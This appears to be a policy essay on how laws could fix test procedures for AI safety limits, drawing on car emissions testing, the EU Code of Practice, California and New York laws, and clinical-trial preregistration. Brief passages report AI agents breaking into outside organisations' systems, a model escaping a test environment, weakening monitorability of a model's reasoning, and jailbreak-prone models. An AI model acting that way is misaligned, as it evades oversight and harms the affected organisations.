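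Many diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but the laboratory procedure did settle what the legal limit meant. Most parts of that procedure have a plausible counterpart in AI. The driving cycle resembles the set of requests, and the road load resembles the effort that the tester puts into an attack. The car's preparation resembles the choice of which copy of the model to test, which a rule would have to specify. According to the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, different hosting companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them has compressed it.

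The analogy is weakest for the judge. A laboratory can check its NOx analyser against a bottle of gas of known concentration, but there is no equivalent for a harmful answer. The nearest substitute is a sample of answers labelled by people, and the network wants evaluators to validate automated scoring against such a sample. A legal procedure would need to include both the judge and the labelled sample, and state how closely the judge's scores must match the labels. It would also have to name a judge that the regulator can store and run for years, which rules out any model that its owner might alter or withdraw.

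### Changing the test without changing the law

The EU introduced the Euro 6 limits when cars were still tested on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), whose urban part dates from 1970. The car idled for 11 seconds, took 4 seconds to reach 15 km/h, held that speed for 8 seconds and stopped. After 21 seconds it set off again and reached 32 km/h, and later 50 km/h. The driver drove this 195-second pattern four times and finished with a faster section of 400 seconds, which included ten seconds at 120 km/h. Hardly anyone drives so gently. From September 2017 the EU required new types of car to be tested under the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), and a year later it extended this to nearly all new cars.

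| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1,180 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Distance | about 11 km | about 23.3 km |
| Average speed | 33.6 km/h | 46.5 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131.3 km/h |
| Time standing still | about 24% | about 13% |
| Temperature | 20 to 30 °C | 23 °C, with CO₂ corrected to 14 °C |
| Vehicle weight | broad weight classes | each version's own weight, with options |

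The same car generally has a higher CO₂ figure under WLTP than under the NEDC, by about a fifth on average. EU law set a target of 95 grams of CO₂ per kilometre for the average new car, which legislators had chosen with the NEDC in mind. If they had kept that number and only switched tests, the target would have become much harder to meet, though no one had voted to tighten it.

The EU dealt with this in two steps. Until the end of 2020 it kept the old targets and converted the new measurements. Laboratories tested cars under WLTP, and a computer model called CO2MPAS calculated what each would have scored on the NEDC. If the manufacturer's own NEDC figure was no more than about 4 per cent below the calculated one, the manufacturer could use its own. From 2021 the EU converted the targets instead. Leaving aside an adjustment for vehicle weight, each manufacturer's new target was

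T(WLTP) = T(NEDC) × W/N,

where W and N are the average CO₂ emissions of its 2020 cars under WLTP and NEDC. A manufacturer whose cars averaged 120 under one test and 100 under the other, with an old target of 95, received a new target of 114. It was as far from compliance as before, in proportion. For the EU as a whole, 95 became about 115.

The formula had a weakness, because manufacturers gained from a high W. If the company in this example had declared 126 instead of 120, its target would have been 119.7, and it could have gone back to the honest figure the following year with nearly 6 grams to spare. Manufacturers may declare a higher CO₂ value than the laboratory measures, and in 2018 the Commission found that declared WLTP values were on average 4.5 per cent above the measured ones. The legislators responded by using measured values as the baseline for later targets. The 2025 target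 of 93.6 grams is 15 per cent below the measured baseline of roughly 110. With the declared baseline of 115, the same reduction would have given a target of almost 98.

The NOx limit stayed at 80 milligrams per kilometre when the test changed. Whether this made the law stricter depends on the car. For example, a car that emits 40 milligrams per kilometre, plus an extra 440 milligrams while its engine is cold, averages 80 over the 11 km of the NEDC and just passes. The longer WLTP cycle spreads the cold-start emissions over more kilometres, so the average falls to 59. Another car, whose NOx rises steeply at high speed, could go from a pass to a fail. Keeping the same limit after a change of test can therefore change how strict the law is, so a legislature should keep it only as a deliberate choice.

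A rule with an annexed AI test would need to provide for such a change from the start. It should refer to a dated version of the test. Before a new version takes over, the regulator should run both versions on the same models. It should rely on its own measurements, so that developers have nothing to gain by inflating the baseline. The regulator should also state in advance how it will derive the new limit and how long a pass on the old test remains valid.

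Running two tests side by side is cheaper for AI models than for cars, but converting the limit from the old test to the new one is harder. Multiplying by a ratio fails when a score can be zero, as MiniMax M2's was in part of Zhang's experiment, because zero times any ratio is still zero. A better method might be to keep a panel of reference models, including some just inside the limit and some just outside, and choose the new limit so that the same models pass. This will not always be possible, because a new test may rank models near the limit differently. In that case the regulator has to admit that it is changing the standard as well as the test. The models in the panel would also have to remain available, and developers frequently retire theirs.

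### What exists for AI so far

No Western government has yet attached a test protocol of this kind to a limit on frontier models. China's standard sets part of a protocol by fixing the numbers of questions and the pass marks. Most of the relevant work elsewhere is voluntary guidance on how to test well.

The American draft, NIST AI 800-2, is an example. NIST wrote it for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, and describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and in July the international network was still citing the initial draft. The Box Commons, a little-known group, pressed NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to address evaluation for certification and to recognise behavioural safety as a separate field, since regulators and insurers increasingly use such results. The request is fair, because a procedure that a laboratory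 may adapt to its purposes can be useless as a legal test even if it is excellent science.

NIST has since moved further towards flexibility. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft from NIST, describes a four-stage method for each organisation to build an assessment tailored to its own needs. That suits a hospital or a bank choosing software, but it is close to the opposite of type approval, where every applicant takes the same test. A separate NIST programme is closer to a common test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme in which anyone may submit a model for testing on data that the developer has not seen. Participation is voluntary, however, and NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

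The international network's first document on best practice, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), contains much that a regulator could copy. The network recommends that evaluators number each version of a test, so that anyone can trace a result to the exact version used. Evaluators should also keep full logs, including the judge's, and record the model version, the provider and every setting. They should tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another set that they have not looked at while tuning. The network calls failure to do this one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in the field.

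However, the document does not cover tests of safeguards, even automated tests of whether a model refuses. It also leaves out tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, the interpretation of results, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The network has thus made most progress on automatically graded capability benchmarks, but a legal limit on harmful answers would depend largely on the parts it has deferred.

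The British government is also avoiding mandates for now. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out a plan to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute says explicitly that it does not seek to impose requirements. This order may be sensible, since vehicle regulators could hardly have written their procedure before engineers knew how to measure exhaust. But it means the first view currently describes something governments might do later.

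The EU's AI Act allows for a common test procedure through harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. But the standards bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has concentrated on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a standard covers them. The code requires their evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but these criteria do not specify which test to run.

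The closest thing to a fixed safety test for chatbots is AILuminate, a benchmark first released in December 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. It tests a model with about 12,000 undisclosed requests in twelve categories of hazard, and a group of judge models checks the answers against a written standard. A model is "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1 per cent of its answers are judged to violate the standard. The other grades compare the model's violation rate with that of a reference built from two of the safest small open models. "Very Good" means less than half the reference's rate, "Good" between half and one and a half times that rate, "Fair" up to three times, and "Poor" anything above.

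Relative grades have the advantage of adjusting when the test changes. If MLCommons replaces the requests with harder ones, the reference's violation rate rises too, and the grade boundaries move with it. But a model's grade can also change because the reference was replaced. Suppose the reference violates the standard in 2 per cent of its answers and a model does so in 1.8 per cent, which earns a "Good". If a safer reference with a rate of 1 per cent is then adopted, the same model drops to "Fair" with no change in its behaviour. A legal limit of this kind would need to freeze the reference or state openly that the standard tightens as the industry improves, as some legislators might well want.

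Demand for a common standard is growing in American politics, but proposals for how to measure still lack detail. The November proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI has "no common measuring stick". Under it, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them with an implementation plan within six months. The proposal contains no procedure for deciding a model's level.

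The proposal is modelled on two existing scales that differ in how much they rely on expert judgement. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much of each radioactive isotope they hold, so an inspector can compare an inventory with a table. Biosafety levels depend much more on expert judgement about the organism and the work. An AI hazard scale would probably resemble biosafety levels, at least at first. Six months might be enough to agree on descriptions of the levels, but agreeing on tests that reliably assign models to those levels looks considerably harder.

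Congress may leave a new agency to write the test procedure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation regime and the government could block dangerous models. One of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release. Such delegation fits the first view and resembles the European arrangement in which legislators set emission limits and the Commission writes the test procedure. But the agency would have to issue a binding, public test rather than decide case by case what evidence it finds persuasive.

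### The objection that AI tests go out of date

The NEDC's urban section stayed in use for more than four decades. No AI test could last that long, and many are out of date within months. Models reach the top of the scale, as happened in Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns, or the questions end up in their training data. Attackers also invent methods that the official test doesn't include. An outdated safeguard test is worse than a useless one, because it gives an official pass to a model that resists only last year's attacks. Lawmaking is slow. The United Nations body responsible for WLTP adopted it in 2014, and the EU began applying it only three and a half years later.

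Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, accepts much of this and still argues for public, standardised tests. Taylor set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company. Taylor thinks AI testing comes too late in the process. Chipmakers used to learn that a wafer had failed only at the end of the production line, but they now measure at every step and can find where the fault occurred. AI systems are still mostly tested as finished products, and new ones appear every six months. Taylor proposes that government engineers build the tests with the developers' own teams, and that a set of evaluations be published alongside the classified ones. The 2023 effort lacked the money and access to do this.

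This reply seems right on speed, since engineers who see a model during training will notice sooner that a test has stopped working. But it does not explain how a legal limit can survive frequent changes to the test. Taylor's own precedent is more helpful there. Since 1995 NIST has run a scheme that validates cryptographic products against a federal standard, FIPS 140, and government agencies buy products that have passed. Taylor proposes using federal purchasing in the same way for AI, with suppliers stating which constraints they checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. When the third version of FIPS 140 replaced the second, NIST let existing certificates run until September 2026, so buyers and suppliers knew years ahead when the old test would stop counting. An AI certificate could work similarly but last only months.

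Taylor also responds to the worry that published tests teach adversaries what to evade, pointing out that the cryptographic algorithms that protect federal systems are public and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison holds for a test's method but less well for its questions. A published cipher remains secure because the key is secret, but a developer who has the exact test questions can train a model to answer those and little else.

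Another reply is that some parts of a protocol become outdated faster than others. Individual requests and jailbreaks become outdated quickly, but the definition of a harmful answer, the number of attempts and the aggregation rule can stay the same for years, because they express what the legislature wants to prevent. The network's advice to build tests from separate, interchangeable modules suits this difference. A regulator could draw new requests every few months from a population that the rule describes, check the new set against reference models and leave the rest of the procedure alone. It would be a mistake to fix the exact requests for years, as vehicle law fixes a speed for every second of a test.

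Capability tests need even more freedom, since the tester may have to adapt the prompts to each model. A law could fix the tester's resources, such as hours of expert work and amount of computation, and leave the choice of prompts open. Two competent teams with equal resources may then get different results from the same model, which removes some of the certainty that made a single procedure attractive. That loss is probably acceptable for dangerous capabilities, because a uniform prompt that suits one model badly would make that model look harmless.

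## Second view: let developers set the criteria and justify them

If testers have to adapt a capability test to each model, perhaps the law should not specify the test. On the second view, the law should instead require each developer to choose measurable criteria, justify them and disclose how it tested the model. The developer would set the numbers because it knows the model best.

The main argument is that nobody yet knows which numbers and procedures are right. If a legislature wrote one of Zhang's twelve judge prompts into a law, it would be choosing without human labels to show which prompt was most accurate. That choice might bind everyone for years.

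Models also differ in ways that a common procedure handles badly. In the study of medical chatbots, the two judges nearly agreed about one model but disagreed widely about another. Correcting for a judge's errors requires people to label a sample of each model's answers, and the developer has the answers and the staff to do this. The developer also knows which system prompt, filters and monitoring will be used with the model.

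Another argument is that this approach makes companies responsible for weaknesses they know about. A company that passes an official test has complied with the law, even if its engineers know of a weakness that the test misses. It could not use that excuse if it had to defend its own criteria. Britain moved its offshore oil industry to a system of this kind after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Since the 1990s, each operator has had to write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its installation is safe, and the regulator has to accept it before the installation operates.

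Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's version of the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while governments that wait leave society exposed. If companies design their own practices and have to disclose the evidence for them, they argue, later lawmakers will know more than today's do. Verification requires public bodies that can check the companies' claims. They take the phrase "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's legislature cited when it passed its law.

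### What the European code requires

The most detailed legal version of this view is a chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers sign the code voluntarily, as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

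Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define tiers, or levels of danger, for each of the four risks and to justify how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must define them by the model's capabilities, but may add other metrics, such as the model's propensities. A tier can therefore include a harmful-answer rate, but none has to. If the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the developer from going ahead until it has reduced the risk.

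The glossary defines "appropriate" but not "measurable". This matters for thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1, which a model crosses if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A developer could test this by giving novices laboratory tasks and letting half of the novices use the model. Suppose that 10 per cent of the unaided group and 18 per cent of the aided group succeed. The tier is measurable in the sense that the developer has measured a difference in success rates, but it is still unclear whether 8 points amount to "meaningful" help. Measure 3.4 is looser still because it accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

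The developer must also build in a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the test, tests that did not bring out its full ability, and users who get round the safeguards. The code also mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments, which is especially useful because a developer can check it. If attackers succeeded twice as often against a developer's last model as its tests had predicted, the developer has a reason to double the measured rate this time. But the code does not specify how large the margin should be, so two developers with identical results could choose margins of 1 point and 10 points and each call its margin appropriate.

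The code is strongest on disclosure. The developer sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all test results that matter for understanding the risks. It must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the model's scores with human scores, between model versions and between evaluation settings. A developer that tried twelve judge prompts would presumably have to report all twelve results, but could report just one if it had tried only one.

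The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five are enough to show what a test looks like but not to check the judge. If the judge mislabels 10 per cent of answers, the chance that five random samples include a mislabelled one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

With 30 samples it would be about 96 per cent, so the office has good reason to use its right to ask for more.

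The glossary gives examples of how to meet the three criteria in Appendix 3.1, which are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer can show internal validity through large samples, statistical power, agreement between annotators, keeping test questions out of the training data, and repeating the test while varying parts of it. The last example is close to what Zhang did, and a developer that followed it would discover how much its score depends on the procedure. However, it is one example among many, and the glossary mentions varying the strength of the prompts and the safeguards, but not the judge's instructions.

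Reproducibility means getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. All twelve of Zhang's judge prompts could be reproducible, since each might give the same rate every time anyone used it. Reproducibility protects against sloppy work and fabricated results, but it doesn't help a developer choose which of the twelve rates to compare with its limit.

The developer can wait to send its report until it places the model on the market, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The AI Office therefore receives the developer's argument at about the time the model is released, whereas the British offshore regulator must accept a safety case before work begins.

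### When a new model counts as "similarly safe"

The code comes closest to a numerical test in Appendix 2.2, which lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment. If a model has this status for a given risk, the developer need not bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. If the status covers every risk, the developer may also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

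To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If rewording a judge prompt can move a score by ten points, it is unclear what counts as negligible. The benchmarks in Appendix 2.2 measure capabilities, so the swings Zhang found in harmful-answer rates do not carry over directly. If a program marks multiple-choice answers, there is no judge prompt to reword. But capability scores can also depend on the procedure, as Gringras found when open questions replaced multiple-choice ones on a general-knowledge test.

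Running both models under the same procedure removes shifts that affect them equally, but not shifts that affect one more than the other. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 more than tripled between two of Zhang's wordings. Two models from one developer will probably react more alike than those two did, but the developer should still have to show this, because the clause compares models with close scores, and Zhang's rankings changed where scores were close.

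Chance alone also causes trouble. Suppose that both models would answer 70 per cent of questions correctly in the long run, and that the benchmark has 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points, and the usual 95 per cent margin is about 9 points either way. With 2,000 questions it would be just under 3. The new model also has to match the reference on every benchmark. On five independent benchmarks, a model of exactly equal ability would come out no higher on all five only about 3 per cent of the time, leaving ties aside. The clause can therefore work only if it tolerates some increase, and the code does not state how much.

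The phrase could mean that any difference smaller than the test's own margin of error is negligible. A developer could then qualify a model that scores 8 points higher on a 200-question benchmark, but not one that scores 8 points higher on 2,000 questions, so a less precise test would make it easier to qualify. The phrase could also mean that the margin of error must itself be negligible. That would take thousands of questions, although the same sentence calls for "light-weight" benchmarks. Appendix 2.2 supports this stricter reading, since it requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. But it also lets developers disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially raise the risk, again without specifying how large an increase counts as minor.

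A benchmark that has become too easy creates the opposite problem. If the reference model scores 98 per cent and the new one 99, the difference is one percentage point, but the new model makes half as many mistakes.

A usable version of the clause would require the developer to state the largest increase it will ignore, say 2 points, and test both models with several reasonable procedures. The new model would count as similar only if the increase stayed below 2 points under every procedure, after allowing for chance. The code already permits developers to do this, and the AI Office could ask for it in guidance.

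### California and New York

The American state laws leave developers more freedom than the code does. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The law does not require the thresholds to be measurable or to include a margin. When a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but it does not have to explain how it scored them.

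New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same matters. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and give the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. New York could therefore become the first of the two states to specify what a threshold must contain. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed duties "without adequate specificity", and the same criticism applies quite well to the thresholds in the amended Act.

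| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | the developer | the developer | the developer |
| Must they be measurable? | yes | not stated | not stated |
| Safety margin | required, size left open | not stated | not stated |
| Account of the tests | results, scoring and elicitation, sent to the AI Office | published summaries | published summaries |
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | 10²⁵ operations, under the AI Act | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
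| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

Both states' legislatures declared that the public needs "standardized, and objective" information from developers, but neither law standardises any measurement. Two companies could each publish a 5 per cent limit on harmful answers and comply, even if one used the average over repeated attempts and the other used the worst of a hundred attempts.

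The penalties also give developers a reason to make vague promises when the law does not require precise ones. In New York, a large developer faces a penalty of up to a million dollars for failing to follow its own framework, and up to three million for each later violation. Prosecutors can much more easily prove a violation if the company promised to withhold any model with a harmful rate above 2 per cent under a stated protocol than if it promised to withhold any model whose risk is unacceptable. The European requirement that tiers be measurable partly solves this problem, and the American laws would be better if they included it.

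Other states may follow this pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the two laws.

### What the companies' own thresholds look like

These laws largely adopted a practice that companies had started. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks served as a foundation for the European and American rules. The company frameworks therefore give some idea of what developers write when they are allowed to choose their own criteria.

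Developers mostly write their thresholds as descriptions, and none of the thresholds discussed here is a score on a named test. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, describe the people whom a model could help or replace. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has six thresholds, one "High" and one "Critical" in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five are descriptions. The sixth includes a number, because one way for a model to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also consisted almost entirely of descriptions, though one level gave a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an example.

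Companies have a good reason to define thresholds by description: it lets them state what people fear, whereas a score is only evidence about it and loses its meaning once models reach the top of the scale. They then use scores as evidence of whether a model has crossed a described threshold. In its test of influence campaigns, Anthropic judged the result inconclusive although the score lay in the range for its upper threshold. Its reasons were respectable, and a regulator with the same score might have reached the same view, but a number does not limit a company that may overrule it.

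Developers can also rewrite the criteria. Anthropic's first framework tied specific safeguards to specific capability levels, and version 3.0, from early 2026, loosened that link. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not honour. Several smaller revisions have followed, including version 3.1, issued in April to clarify two points of wording. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with a section on external review.

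Both state laws let a developer change its criteria if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This keeps the public informed, but a developer could still relax a threshold that its next model is about to cross, and could sincerely believe its justification. Because tests do improve, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer changed a threshold to reflect a better test or to let its model pass.

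### Why the hard number is training compute

The laws do contain some exact figures. California and New York define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, but they don't specify how probable one must be for the risk to be "material". The laws also sort models by training compute. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the two states apply their rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

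Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does fairly well on all three criteria, but a safety score fails the first because it can't be measured until the model has been trained.

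For a standard language model, developers estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the European presumption but not for the American laws.

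Even this number depends on how operations are counted. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can raise the number of operations the chips perform from about six per parameter per token to about eight. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations according to the formula would then have used 1.07 × 10²⁶ when counted on the hardware. The American texts refer to the "quantity of computing power" used and do not specify which figure applies.

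It is also unclear where training begins. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU's AI Act also mentions generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Counting that step can greatly change the compute total for a small model that learns from a large model's answers. Still, most of these choices change the total modestly, and the legal limits are a factor of ten apart. Few models will be close enough to either limit for the counting method to matter.

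More fundamentally, compute is a poor stand-in for danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's threshold although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training methods also become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and would fall outside both regimes. Giving a trained model better tools or more time to reason can also make it more dangerous without changing its training compute.

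The threshold can also catch too many models. In a statement published with the code, the chairs who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter wrote that they had assumed the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the compute threshold, consider capability-based thresholds and let developers contest the presumption quickly.

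These faults are serious in a measure of risk but tolerable in a filter, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line only has to do some paperwork. It is more worrying when a dangerous model stays below the line, because its developer then has no duty to set any criteria.

### Who checks the justifications

A duty to justify has little force unless someone reads the justification and can reject it. The European Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, impose fines and order a developer to withdraw a model. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and may use its formal powers if the dialogues fall short.

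The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

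OpenAI and Anthropic have since faced questions about incidents in which their AI agents gained access to outside organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, the EU AI Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists questions about the number of incidents, changes to the companies' risk assessments, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

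As publicly reported, none of these requests concerns the meaning of "measurable" or "negligible". This is understandable, because dealing with an agent that has broken into another company's systems is more urgent than defining terms. But the code's standards will stay this loose until the office rejects a justification or publishes guidance.

In an open letter to EU leaders, also described in the newsletter, The Future Society and other organisations object that the act's most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including reported compute use and test results. The code's drafting chairs had already supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude in their report that California must strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the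 government learns enough about serious incidents. They regard SB 53 as a first step that should supply evidence for later laws. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

### Value choices that pass as technical ones

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that more inspectors would not be enough, because regulators often cannot see what they should question. A safety claim depends on judgments about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Developers make these judgments, and the documents present them, if at all, as matters of method.

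OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra provides two of the examples. In capability tests, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which reflects a preference for overstating a danger over missing one. The company also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable. It released Astra anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment as the safeguard, and stated that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. The remaining example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its model Mythos 5.1, a few days before the company committed to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena thinks each decision may be defensible, but objects that better science would not have settled any of them and that nothing obliges the companies to present them as decisions.

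This is mostly right, though it slightly understates what the code requires. Under Measure 7.3, developers must report how they scored a test, and under Measure 10.1 they must keep justifications for their choice of methods and provide them on request. But describing the scoring doesn't explain why the developer chose it. A developer can truthfully report that it took the mean over five attempts without mentioning that the worst of the five would have been a better measure of the risk from someone who needs only one working recipe.

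Martino Lena would let developers, rather than regulators, set the criteria, and considers fixed standards overly optimistic while the technology moves so fast. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make these choices, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would record each decision, and the principles behind it, in that taxonomy. The office could then compare companies, identify consistent outliers and challenge their reasons. For a threshold on harmful answers, the entries might include what counts as harm, how many attempts to allow, how to combine their results and how much error to accept in each direction.

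Some companies will fill in such a form with careful, empty sentences, as many firms do with other mandatory disclosures. But a common scheme makes evasion easier to notice, because readers can see a blank or meaningless entry beside a rival's full one. It also partly solves the American problem of frameworks that no one can compare.

The more serious difficulty is that some choices that move a score are not value choices. Most of the swing in Zhang's experiment came from rephrasing the judge prompt, which expresses no view about harm, so no one would list it in a taxonomy of judgments. Developers should therefore also have to report how far the score moves when they vary each part of the procedure, even where no principle seems to be involved. The AI Office could base this duty on the code's existing requirement to compare scores across evaluation settings. Even then, a developer could look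 at all the results, pick the procedure that suited its model, and then write the reasons.

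## Third view: fix the question and the analysis before the results are seen

On the third view, each developer may propose its own test, but it must file the question, the protocol and the pass mark with the regulator before it has any results, and then stick to them. Because the developer has to choose a procedure before seeing results, it can't pick the one that makes its model look best.

This approach is attractive because a developer can still tailor the test to its product, such as a coding agent or a chatbot for teenagers, but cannot adjust the test after seeing the results.

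Zhang's experiment gives an idea of what the freedom to choose late is worth. DeepSeek V3 stayed under a 20 per cent limit with three of the twelve judge prompts. A developer that had to name a prompt in advance, with no idea which ones were lenient, would pass a quarter of the time. If it could look at all twelve rates first, it would always pass. Luck helps the late chooser too. The earlier model with a true failure rate of 6 per cent had a 28 per cent chance of passing under a 5 per cent limit. If its developer runs three such tests with new questions each time and reports only the best, the chance rises to

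1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63 per cent.

### What a drug company has to settle in advance

Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. Their shared rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings regulators and drug companies together. Its guideline E9 covers the statistics of clinical trials, and FDA (1998) issued it as guidance in the United States. The strictest parts concern confirmatory trials, the late trials meant to provide firm evidence for a claim. The company has to write the protocol before such a trial begins.

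The protocol names a primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial has succeeded. The definition needs to be precise, because "mortality" could mean the share of patients alive after two years or how long patients survive. A recurring event, such as a seizure, could count once per patient or every time it happens, much like the choice between using the worst of several attempts and using the mean. FDA considers redefining the endpoint after unblinding almost always unacceptable.

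Unblinding is the moment when the company learns which patients received the drug. Until then, in the ideal case, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know. If the treating doctors can't avoid knowing, other medical staff who don't know should assess the patients. In large trials a committee often does this. It might read the file on every suspected heart attack and decide which ones count. A tester can blind an AI test with little effort by removing the models' names and shuffling the new model's answers with an older model's before the judge sees them. The blinding may still fail, since the judge may recognize a model by its style, much as side effects can reveal who is taking a drug.

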